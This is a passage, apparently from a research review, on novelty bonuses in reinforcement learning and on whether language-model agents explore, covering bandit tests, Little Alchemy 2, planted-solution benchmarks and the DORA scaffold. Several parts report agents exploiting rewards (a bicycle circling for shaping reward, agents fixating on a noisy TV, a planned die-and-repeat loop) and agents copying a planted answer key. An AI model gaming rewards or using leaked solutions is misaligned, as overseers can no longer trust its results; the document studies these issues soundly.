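Even if an agent never loses its place, its novelty bonus can shrink too early. Suppose a count-based bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, and the agent needs 100 attempts to get past an obstacle at the end of a corridor. By then, the bonus in the corridor is a tenth of its initial value. If the task's first reward lies far beyond the obstacle, the agent may have little reason to keep trying.

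When Savinov and colleagues ran ICM in their mazes without task reward, its coverage rose briefly, peaked and then declined. They point out that in a real task the peak might come before the agent finds its first reward, so each new game would need careful tuning.

One response is to learn faster before the bonus fades. Burda and colleagues trained RND agents on different numbers of parallel copies of *Montezuma's Revenge* while keeping the bonus fading at the same rate. Agents with more copies had more experience to learn from at each update and scored higher after a similar number of updates. The average score eventually reached 7,570 with 32 copies and 10,070 with 1,024.

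The other response is to renew the bonus, as Never Give Up does. Yuan presents that agent as the answer to vanishing rewards, but it seems to need very long training. In a comparison limited to 50 million frames, Le and colleagues found that it averaged 2,062 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, below RND's 2,475. Hou and colleagues wrote their own version because no official code was available, and it scored zero in 50 million steps. The original agent trained for far longer, so these runs may have been too short for a fair test.

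A faded bonus can also come back by itself. In Hou and colleagues' run on the same game, LPM's reward declined as the agent exhausted the area it knew, then jumped at around 20 million steps when the agent entered a new one. But it is hard to get the agent to a new area while the reward is low.

### Bonuses that change the best policy

A bonus can also change which policy is best, so that even an agent that learned perfectly would do the wrong thing. In the standard example, which doesn't involve novelty, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle in 1998 to ride to a goal and gave it a small extra reward whenever it moved closer. There was no penalty for moving away, so the bicycle learned to ride in circles. If each lap takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back, and it earns 1 point for each metre closer, it can earn 10 points a lap for ever.

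In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed which extra rewards are safe from this. Yuan states their theorem. Give every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent

f = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof comes from adding up the extra reward over T steps, with later steps discounted as usual:

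[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The term γᵀφ(s_T) shrinks toward zero over a long run, and in tasks that end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. That leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

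A cycle therefore brings no net gain. With γ = 1, a lap begins and ends in the same state, so it adds φ(s₀) − φ(s₀) = 0. With γ below 1, a single lap can add or subtract a little, but later terms make up the difference and the total is still −φ(s₀). If its potential were minus its distance from the goal, the bicycle would gain 10 points on the approach and lose 10 on the way back. Yuan applies a potential of this kind to a 10 × 10 grid in which every step costs a point, and the agent learns considerably faster.

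Novelty bonuses generally don't have this form, and Yuan acknowledges that they may change the optimal policy. A count-based bonus rewards an agent for walking from one unfamiliar room to another and again for walking back. This distortion fades as the counts rise, but it never fades when the bonus is based on prediction error and the agent can watch a noisy TV. Watching the TV can then be the best policy for the reward the agent receives.

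A novelty bonus can lead an agent astray even without noise. Savinov and colleagues tested a reference agent whose bonus measured new ground perfectly, using true map coordinates, so static could not increase it. In a task that involved collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, this agent scored slightly lower on average than an agent with no bonus (8.97 against 9.41). Videos showed that it sometimes ran around too much and missed objects.

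When they designed RND, Burda and colleagues anticipated another cycle that an agent could exploit. Their agent counts future novelty beyond "game over". If it counted future points in the same way, it could collect points near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly. They therefore had it count future points only until the end of each game.

Making every bonus potential-based would not solve the problem, because the designer needs to know in advance roughly which states are promising, and in a game like *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent is supposed to find that out. The theorem also implies that in an environment with no task reward, where all policies are equally good, a potential-based bonus leaves them equally good, so it can't make exploring better than standing still. Never Give Up gets around this because its bonus-free policy can learn from the experience that its other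 policies collect.

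## Do language models explore when nobody tells them to seek novelty?

The agents in the last two sections explored because researchers added a novelty reward to their training. A language-model agent usually has no such reward, so how much it explores depends on the text it learned from, later training on tasks, and the wording of its prompt. Researchers have measured exploration with slot machines, a crafting game, mazes, and software tasks where the answer was left visible. Some of their prompts ask the agent to explore or discover things, which should make it more likely to explore than in ordinary use.

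### Slot machines

Early evidence comes from the gambler's problem described in the first section. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button paid out with probability 0.6 and the other four each with probability 0.4. The prompt described the problem and gave the results so far, and the models' weights never changed. A run usually lasted 100 presses.

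The researchers wrote 32 prompts by varying the cover story, the format of the history and the form of the answer, among other things. The only combination that explored reliably on this problem was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that the model should balance exploration and exploitation, gave a count and an average for each button instead of the raw list of results, and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

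Most of the other combinations led to suffix failure, in which the agent at some point stops pressing the best button and never presses it again. Running the agent for longer doesn't help, because it gets no new information about a button it doesn't press. A greedy rule, which tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average, fails in the same way. If the best button gives no reward on its first press (a 40% chance) and at least one other button does (an 87% chance), the greedy rule never goes back to the best button. Its average is 0, and the other button's average always stays above 0. This sequence alone causes suffix failure in about 35% of the greedy rule's runs.

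Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent never pressed the best button in the second half. This happened in 48% of runs with the greedy rule and 1–2% with standard bandit algorithms. It happened in 5 out of 10 runs when GPT-4 had the plainest prompt, and in none of 10 when it had the successful prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button rather than a single choice, it explored too much. It kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

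In longer tests of 200 presses, GPT-4 failed less often with the summary of past results (3% of runs) than with the raw list (12%). But it didn't earn more with the summary. On a scale where 0 means always pressing a bad button and 1 means always pressing the best one, its median score was 0.54 with the summary and 0.65 with the raw list, compared with 0.60 for the greedy rule. Exploring gives up some immediate reward, and 200 presses may be too few to make up for it. In a 500-press test of the plainest prompt, where suffix failures had more time to lower the reward, GPT-4 earned substantially less than the standard algorithms.

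In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of limited exploration in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model could press buttons 50 times. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses because they had settled on the best one they had found so far.

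When the researchers filled the history with repetitions of one button, the smallest model chose that button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

This greediness persists even when a model knows the right method. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out and follow UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a count-based bonus, like the one in the first section, to each button's average. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even after a correct calculation, it chose the best button it had already tried 58% of the time and the button its calculation favoured only 21% of the time. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

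When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it came close to UCB's performance, so it could evidently use information well but did not seek it out. Reinforcement learning on the buttons' payouts also helped, raising the smallest model's coverage by 12 percentage points. Adding one point during training for each untried button raised its coverage from about 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models but didn't test any. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues trained models on ten kinds of information-gathering task, including twenty questions and Battleship, and report that the skill transfers to kinds of task left out of the training.

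### A game that grows as you explore it

Many real discoveries lead to others, which a task with a fixed set of buttons can't reproduce. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) therefore used *Little Alchemy 2*, a game about combining elements. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and each successful pair gives them something new to combine, as when water and fire make steam. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (1.3%) produce anything. The researchers gave five models 500 attempts each and compared them with records of 29,493 people.

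| Player | Average number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The human average covers at most 500 attempts per person, but 90% of people made fewer, and the mean was about 160. People therefore found more elements than GPT-4o with far fewer attempts. The lead o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had over people is also less impressive than it looks, because they kept playing after most people had stopped.

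To compare strategies, the researchers tested which properties of an element predicted that a player would use it. One was uncertainty, which they defined as

√(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the total number of attempts and t is the number of times the player has used the element. In this report's terms, that is a count-based measure of novelty. The other property was empowerment, which measures how many further discoveries an element makes possible. "Human" can lead to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player guided by empowerment would prefer "human" even after using it many times.

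People used both uncertainty and empowerment to guide their choices. Most of the models relied on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made the models choose rarely used elements more often but had no clear effect on empowerment. Most of the extra combinations they tried produced nothing, because 99% of combinations in the game fail, so preferring what is new was a poor strategy.

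The evidence on why o1 did better is indirect, because the researchers couldn't inspect its reasoning or internal workings. Instead, they compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the other model trained to reason at length, with that of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more before each choice, especially about past attempts and likely outcomes. They also found that, inside Llama 3.1 70B, uncertainty was easiest to detect in layer 2 and empowerment in layer 72, while the signals that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1. The researchers suggest that models like Llama settle on a choice before they have processed empowerment, and that written reasoning gives them more time.

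That explanation is plausible, but a correlation in an early layer doesn't show that the model's choice is already fixed there. Alternatively, o1 may have memorized more of the recipes for a popular game.

### Separating poor exploration from poor use of what is known

A low score can mean that an agent never found the rewards or that it found them and failed to collect them. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two by imagining a perfect player who knows only what the agent has seen so far:

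exploration gap = best possible return − perfect player's return

exploitation gap = perfect player's return − agent's return

The two gaps add up to all the reward the agent missed. In the researchers' example, the best possible return is 15. At first the agent earns 9, the most its knowledge allows, so the exploration gap is 6 and the exploitation gap is 0. In the next episode it tries an unfamiliar route and earns only 3, but a player that used what the agent now knows perfectly could earn 12. The missed reward has doubled to 12, even though the exploration gap has halved to 3. The other 9 points are the exploitation gap, which grew because the agent spent the episode exploring.

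They tested 11 models, all but one from 2024, in grids of rooms and in mazes that contained balls worth 1 to 10 points. An agent could collect up to three balls per episode, and the layout stayed the same across episodes. They prompted the agent to explore and gather information about the balls. The table gives results for some of the models in the grids. The gaps are fractions of the best possible return in the last episode.

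| Agent | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Rooms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Random moves | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 39% |

Only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro had significantly smaller exploration gaps than an agent moving at random, and 9 of the 11 models covered fewer rooms than the random agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected more points on average than o1-mini (13.1 against 11.8) but gathered much less information about the grid, because it kept returning to balls it had already found. Ranking the two by points alone would have made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look like the better explorer.

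The method needs an environment simple enough for someone to calculate perfect play, which rules out most real tasks.

### Solutions left in plain sight

In real tasks, agents often come across useful information that they weren't looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested whether agents investigate such information, a tendency they call environmental curiosity. They placed complete solutions inside three sets of tasks: command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench), bugs in real software projects (SWE-Bench Verified), and everyday chores in simulated apps such as email (AppWorld). In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

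An agent discovers the solution when the file or command appears in its output, and interacts with it when it issues a command that refers to it, for example to open the file. The researchers ran ten attempts per task with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, and with a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The last column of the table is the interaction rate divided by the discovery rate.

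| Tasks | Model | Discovered | Interacted | Interacted, if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
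| | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs agents ignore the solutions they discover, which is true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld but not for two of the three models on Terminal-Bench, which used most of the solutions they saw. Having a solution present raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by only 1 to 3 percentage points on the other two benchmarks.

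Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. If c of n attempts at a task interact with the solution, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts does so is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b rises from 37.1% at k = 1 to 82.5% at k = 10. On most tasks, then, the model used the solution at least once in ten attempts, so it was capable of noticing it.

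The standard Terminal-Bench prompt in the study tells the agent to investigate every file it discovers, so the 37.1% figure doesn't show what gpt-oss-120b does by default. The researchers also tried weaker prompts.

| Instruction | Interacted with the solution | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of exploring | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| Explore first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Explore first and be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
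| Explore first and reflect after each step | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Explore first and investigate every file | 37.1% | 44.5% |

Asking the agent to be curious raised the interaction rate by less than a point, while telling it exactly what to do raised the rate by about eight. Even with exact instructions, the agent did not interact with the file in most runs, so the study partly measures a failure to follow instructions. The prompts that raised interaction also raised success on the original tasks, where no solution had been left for the agent to find.

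As the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to medium to high, its interaction rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 28% to 37%. The rate rose from under 1% to 17% on SWE-Bench and stayed near zero on AppWorld.

On SWE-Bench, the researchers gave some agents a file-editing tool as well as the basic command line. The tool improved success in nearly every comparison but made agents less likely to use the solution. For gpt-oss-120b, interaction with the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. The researchers suspect that agents without an editor have to look around more instead of going straight to editing. They say removing the editor roughly doubles interaction, though in one of their four comparisons it rose only from 19.0% to 21.5%.

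The researchers also fine-tuned Command A on AppWorld's own practice tasks. This version solved more AppWorld tasks on a single attempt than the version trained on the broader range of command-line jobs (44.2% against 34.5%), but it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version solved more tasks (69% against about 66%). That lead is small and rests on three training runs of each version, but the pattern also appeared without planted solutions. The researchers think such training teaches agents to expect their commands to return what they asked for, because in successful examples the commands nearly always do. They tried three ways of training agents to notice the unexpected, including removing files partway through a task, but none increased interaction with the planted solutions.

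### Does using the solution look like cheating?

An agent might understand what the file is but leave it alone because copying an answer seems dishonest. A low interaction rate would then reflect good behaviour rather than a lack of curiosity.

Engländer and colleagues also tested whether agents don't use the solution because they suspect a trap. They took runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution but never used it, and had GLM-4.7 read what the agent wrote in the three turns after each sighting. It found no case in which an agent gave suspicion as a reason. In 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks, the agent said it preferred its own approach. Most often the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution at all, and in most of the other cases it mentioned the solution and moved on.

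This doesn't settle whether agents left the solution unused because they thought using it would be cheating, since the researchers had no category for that reason. Such cases might have been counted under "prefers own approach" or among those where the agent mentioned the solution and moved on. The second group made up 44.6% of gpt-oss-120b's cases on Terminal-Bench. The method also can't detect a reason the agent never wrote down.

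Another of their experiments is better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, they put the solution in a file called "README.md", an ordinary name that doesn't suggest an answer key. If honesty had been holding the agents back, the new name should have raised the interaction rate, but it was 37.5%, almost the same as before. Reminding the agent to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant raised the rate to 53%, which also suggests inattention, though an agent could take the reminder as permission. When the prompt told the agent to find the file and run it, it did so in 95% of runs, but that instruction also gives permission.

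Cheating is unlikely to be the main explanation on Terminal-Bench. The evidence against it is weaker for AppWorld, where agents almost never used the command and the researchers didn't try a neutral name for it. A better test would be to tell agents they may use anything they find, without mentioning the solution.

### Which weaknesses depend on the strength of the model?

Some of these weaknesses shrink in stronger models. Copying the most frequent action was mainly a problem for the smallest Gemma model. In Grams and colleagues' study, models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had significantly smaller exploration gaps. Models trained to reason at length did best in both the grids and *Little Alchemy 2*, though o1-mini's coverage fell as the grids grew.

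Greediness is more persistent. The Gemma model with 27 billion parameters tried no more of the ten buttons than the one with 9 billion.

GLM-4.7 used planted solutions more often than its predecessor GLM-4.5 on Terminal-Bench (50% against 35%) but less often on AppWorld (0.3% against 2.5%), although it solved many more AppWorld tasks. Agents may explore less on tasks they can already solve.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and Engländer and colleagues tested no closed frontier model. More reasoning usually helped, so current models probably explore better than these figures suggest, although the AppWorld results are a reason for caution. A later section covers more recent evidence from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions.

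### Agents without a task

The agents discussed so far all had a goal. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied agents without one, using a prompt that told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. The agents could only store memories and send messages to a human operator. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and passed each cycle's closing notes to the next.

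Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies, devised an algorithm that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones", and wrote a program to test it, although it could not run the program. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes. In the other seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended.

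The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy, and Grok 4 showed each pattern once. Szeider set the temperature at or near zero for most models, which may explain some of the consistency between runs.

These runs provide little evidence about whether agents seek novelty without being told to, because the prompt described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The agents also had nothing to explore except their own notes and the operator's replies, so the study mainly shows which subjects the models turn to.

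Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave their agent a folder of files that it could list, read and write. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and set its own tasks. It didn't look through the files unless the prompt encouraged it to, and when it did look, it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Left to choose, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in the text such models learn from.

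The agent also repeated tasks when it failed to record that it had done them. Its choices were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save each task with its actions and the outcome. When they asked it to pick more novel tasks, it did so in the next run, but it never saved the request, so the effect soon wore off.

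## How can a language model be made to choose its actions by novelty?

The simplest method is to ask for novelty in the prompt, but that helps little. As the last section described, telling an agent to be curious raised its use of planted solutions by less than a point. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested a prompt that told the model to try different, more exploratory commands whenever it was stuck in a loop or unsure. On TextWorld, a set of text adventures about finding and cooking food, Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 40.7% to 43.1%, but it ran into slightly more loops (663, up from 612). Mistral Small's score fell from 62.3% to 50.6%.

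A model that is only told to seek novelty has to work out from a long transcript what it has already tried. Other designs keep the language model's weights fixed and give part of that work to the scaffold. Their developers have to decide whether to look for new actions, states or outcomes. If only actions count, the agent will treat a new command that achieves nothing as novel and overlook a new result from a familiar command. Either the language model or a separate program can judge novelty. The program can look for exact matches or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts or images so that similar ones get similar numbers. The record of past experience can be kept in the prompt, in a separate archive or in a small statistical model. Finally, the design needs a way to weigh novelty against the task, as β does in a reward-trained agent.

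### Making the model less certain

Developers usually vary a model's output by raising its temperature. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, tested this on Mixtral-8x7B by having it choose between two buttons whose payouts varied widely around an average. Even when both buttons had the same average, the agent soon settled on one. Raising the temperature hardly changed this, up to the point where the model could no longer write a valid answer. Temperature adds randomness to each token (a word or part of one), but the agent's action depends on the whole answer, and differently worded answers often name the same button.

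Raising the sampling temperature can help on a simple task. Gurjar and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.5 kept Llama 3.1 8B from abandoning the best of five buttons. But in TextWorld, the same model's score fell from 39% at temperature 0 to 14% at 1 and zero at 1.5, as more of its commands became invalid or incoherent.

Rahn and colleagues instead altered the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Their method, EAST, has four steps:

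1. Let the agent play, and store its activations just before each decision.
2. For each decision, generate 25 answers and measure the entropy of the chosen actions. Entropy is zero if every answer names the same button and highest if the answers split evenly.
3. Subtract each run's average activations from the stored ones, then average the results, giving more weight to decisions with high entropy. The result is a steering vector, a direction in the activations that goes with being undecided.
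4. Add this vector to the activations whenever the agent writes an answer in a new run.

The steered agent varied its choices far more than temperature alone had allowed, and its written reasoning expressed more uncertainty. The vector also worked when the researchers presented the same problem with a different story. However, EAST keeps no record of what the agent has tried, so the vector doesn't distinguish a button pressed 50 times from one pressed once. It makes the agent less sure of its choice, which only sometimes leads it to try something new. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), discussed in a later section, similarly distinguishes varying an agent's actions from changing what it predicts.

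### An archive with a language model in charge

Go-Explore keeps a record of states, but its designers had to write rules for which states to save and revisit. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, replaced those rules with questions to GPT-4. Their agent works as follows:

1. The scaffold lists the archived states and asks the model for the most promising one, meaning one likely to lead to a solution or to more novel states. It then restores the game to that state.
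2. It shows the model the current state and the actions already tried there, and asks for the next action. It repeats this for a short run of actions, such as ten in a grid world.
3. After each action, it asks whether the new state is "interestingly new". The prompt explains that such a state is novel and either matters for the task or could be a stepping stone to something else. If the model says yes, the state goes into the archive.

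In larger games, the scaffold saves every state, then prompts the model to remove those that are outdated, fully explored or similar to a more advanced one. The prompt mentions both novelty and the task without specifying how the model should weigh them.

Lu and colleagues tested the agent on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, on a grid-world task of placing one object next to another, and on a TextWorld cooking game. They also replaced parts of the agent with simpler ones. ReAct, the comparison agent in the last row, writes a thought before each action but has no archive.

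| Agent | Game of 24 | Grid world | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Picks archived states at random | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Archives every state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| No list of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| Picks actions at random | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three of the model's choices removed | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore rules | 38% | 4% | 0% |
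| ReAct | 82% | 48% | 56% |

On the Game of 24, the plain list of actions already tried mattered more than all of the model's judgments. Without the list, the agent solved 33% of problems, fewer than when the scaffold made all three choices without the model. Each puzzle takes only three operations, so success depends mostly on trying different ones.

The "archives every state" row is the best test of the model's judgment of novelty. Removing that judgment lowered success by 20 points in the grid world and 28 in the cooking game. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, with a margin of up to 20 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The judgment clearly kept the archive smaller, with about 26 states instead of 204 in the grid world and 4 instead of 22 in the cooking game.

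Lu and colleagues also conclude that the model beats hand-written rules, but the comparison with the original Go-Explore is weak evidence for this. That method explores with random actions, and random actions alone reduced success in the cooking game to zero. It was also built for runs of millions of steps or more, while the grid-world test allowed 250.

The agent's largest lead came in a search for a coin in a maze of 40 rooms. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, it won 22 of 25 games and the comparison agents won none. It kept choosing rooms with unexplored exits and discarding those it had fully explored, and it nearly always found the shortest route. Every agent had the same number of steps, but only this one could jump back to a saved state, which is a large advantage in a maze. Lu and colleagues suggest that where an environment has no saved states, a model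 could follow a stored list of actions back to the chosen place.

The results did not depend much on hints in the prompts. Without them, the agent still had success rates of 96%, 68% and 72% on the three tasks, higher than those of the comparison agents with the same prompts.

### How well do language models judge novelty?

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) tested whether a model can recognise new states from a long record. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 500-frame video of an agent exploring one room of a maze, followed by single frames from another walk. The model correctly identified which part of the second walk was in a room not shown in the video. The researchers suggest using such answers as an intrinsic reward, but the demonstration was small and used only one maze.

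Models do less well when novelty is a matter of degree. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), researchers gave several models a machine-learning research idea and descriptions of related work, and asked for a novelty score from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and avoided calling anything "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same tendency toward middle scores, although the models' written reasons often agreed with those of human judges. Performance improved by 22% when a separate program read a novelty judgment from the model's activations and gave it to the model before it answered, so the activations evidently contained information that was missing from the answers.

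A model that rarely rejects candidates would fill its archive with near-duplicates. GPT-4 rejected most states in the grid world, so this bias toward acceptance may not carry over to simple, concrete comparisons. It is a bigger concern for agents that look for new ideas.

A language model's idea of what is interesting also comes from human text. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Science News that language models are "super normie", but that this may help by leading them to things that are "novel but not too novel". Jakob Foerster of Oxford pointed out that the models' fixed training data limits their inventiveness.

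### DORA: untried actions, with likely ones first

DORA Explorer replaces the model's judgment of novelty with a text match. An action counts as new if the agent has not yet used it under the current observation. In the version Gurjar and colleagues recommend, each step works like this:

1. The scaffold asks the model whether to act greedily or explore. The prompt tells it to explore only if it is stuck in a loop or uncertain.
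2. If the model chooses to act greedily, it writes its most likely action and the scaffold carries it out.
3. If it chooses to explore, it picks a number λ between 0 and 10. Lower values make the choice more random.
4. The model lists 20 possible actions in a single answer. Asking for one action 20 times would mostly produce the same action.
5. The scaffold deletes every action that the agent has already used at this observation.
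6. It scores each remaining action by the formula score = 0.8·m − 0.2·v. Here m is the average log-probability the model gives to the action's tokens, and v is the variance of those log-probabilities. The scaffold rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the remaining actions.
7. It draws an action with probability proportional to e^(λ·score).

Whichever way the agent chose its action, the scaffold then adds it to the record for this observation.

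Suppose the agent is in a kitchen and the model lists four actions: "open fridge", "take knife", "examine stove" and "go west". The agent has already tried the first two here, so the scaffold deletes them. If "examine stove" scores 0.9 and "go west" scores 0.4, the probability of examining the stove is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5λ)). DORA's rescaling never gives a score above 0.8, but only the gap between the scores affects the choice.

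| λ | Examine stove | Go west |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The score does not measure novelty. It is high for commands that the model was likely to write, and the variance term penalises commands containing an odd word. An unusual action therefore scores low even if the agent has never tried it. Novelty affects the choice only when the scaffold removes commands the agent has already tried, and at λ = 10 the agent almost always takes the highest-scoring command that remains.

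This preference for likely actions is important. Gurjar and colleagues built a version of DORA that generated candidates in the same way but picked among them at random. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it scored 15% on TextWorld, compared with 45% for DORA and 29% for the model with a plain prompt. Most untried actions in a text game are useless, so choosing among them at random was worse than not exploring.

### What DORA achieves

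Gurjar and colleagues first tried DORA on the five-button problem from the last section, using a fixed schedule that raised λ from 0 to 40. By their formula, λ is only about 3 halfway through the run, so the agent explores for much of it. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always pressing the best button. Each press of another button adds 0.2 to the regret, so an agent that never pressed the best one in 500 attempts would have a regret of 100.

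| Method (500 presses) | Best button never pressed in second half | Share of presses on best button | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| Greedy rule | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |

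DORA came close to Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm. DORA itself uses no bandit statistics, though the prompt gave the model each button's count and average. DORA beat a temperature of 1.5 by much less than it beat the usual settings, and each language-model figure comes from only 20 runs.

The main test was TALES, a collection of five sets of text games. The table gives DORA's average score as a percentage of the maximum, followed by the best score from five kinds of prompt.

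| Model | TextWorld | TextWorldExpress | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.4 / 31.4 | 51.2 / 48.9 | 2.8 / 2.8 | 19.0 / 13.5 | 1.4 / 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 / 43.1 | 52.9 / 60.4 | 2.8 / 0 | 16.9 / 15.9 | 2.2 / 2.9 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 74.3 / 62.3 | 43.1 / 42.5 | 2.8 / 0 | 32.4 / 26.7 | 2.9 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.1 / 67.0 | 85.3 / 83.9 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 63.4 / 54.4 | 5.2 / 5.6 |

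DORA had the highest score on TextWorld and ScienceWorld with every model, though a few of those leads are within the margin of error. It never led on Jericho, a set of long adventures written for human players. The 2.8% on AlfWorld, a set of household chores, is one success in 36 attempts. Gurjar and colleagues accept that exploring better can't make up for weak reasoning.

DORA had a larger effect on loops, defined as repeats of the same action at the same observation. Llama 3.1 8B looped at least 612 times on TextWorld with the prompts and 185 times with DORA. On AlfWorld, the count fell from at least 721 to 111. DORA also escaped 19.5% of its TextWorld loops within three steps, compared with 3.6% for the best prompt. That was 36 escapes against 24, so most of the improvement in the escape rate came from having fewer loops to escape.

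The agent did this while choosing to explore on only 4% of its steps in TextWorld. Timing seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers replaced the model's own decisions about when to explore with the fixed schedule from the bandit test, Mistral Small's TextWorld score fell from 70% to 9%. The model still has to detect that it is stuck, and the filter doesn't apply when it acts greedily. Gurjar and colleagues suggest that an explicit loop detector might be a better trigger.

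DORA uses about twice as many tokens as a prompt that merely encourages exploration. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which most closed models don't provide.

### How to defeat the filter

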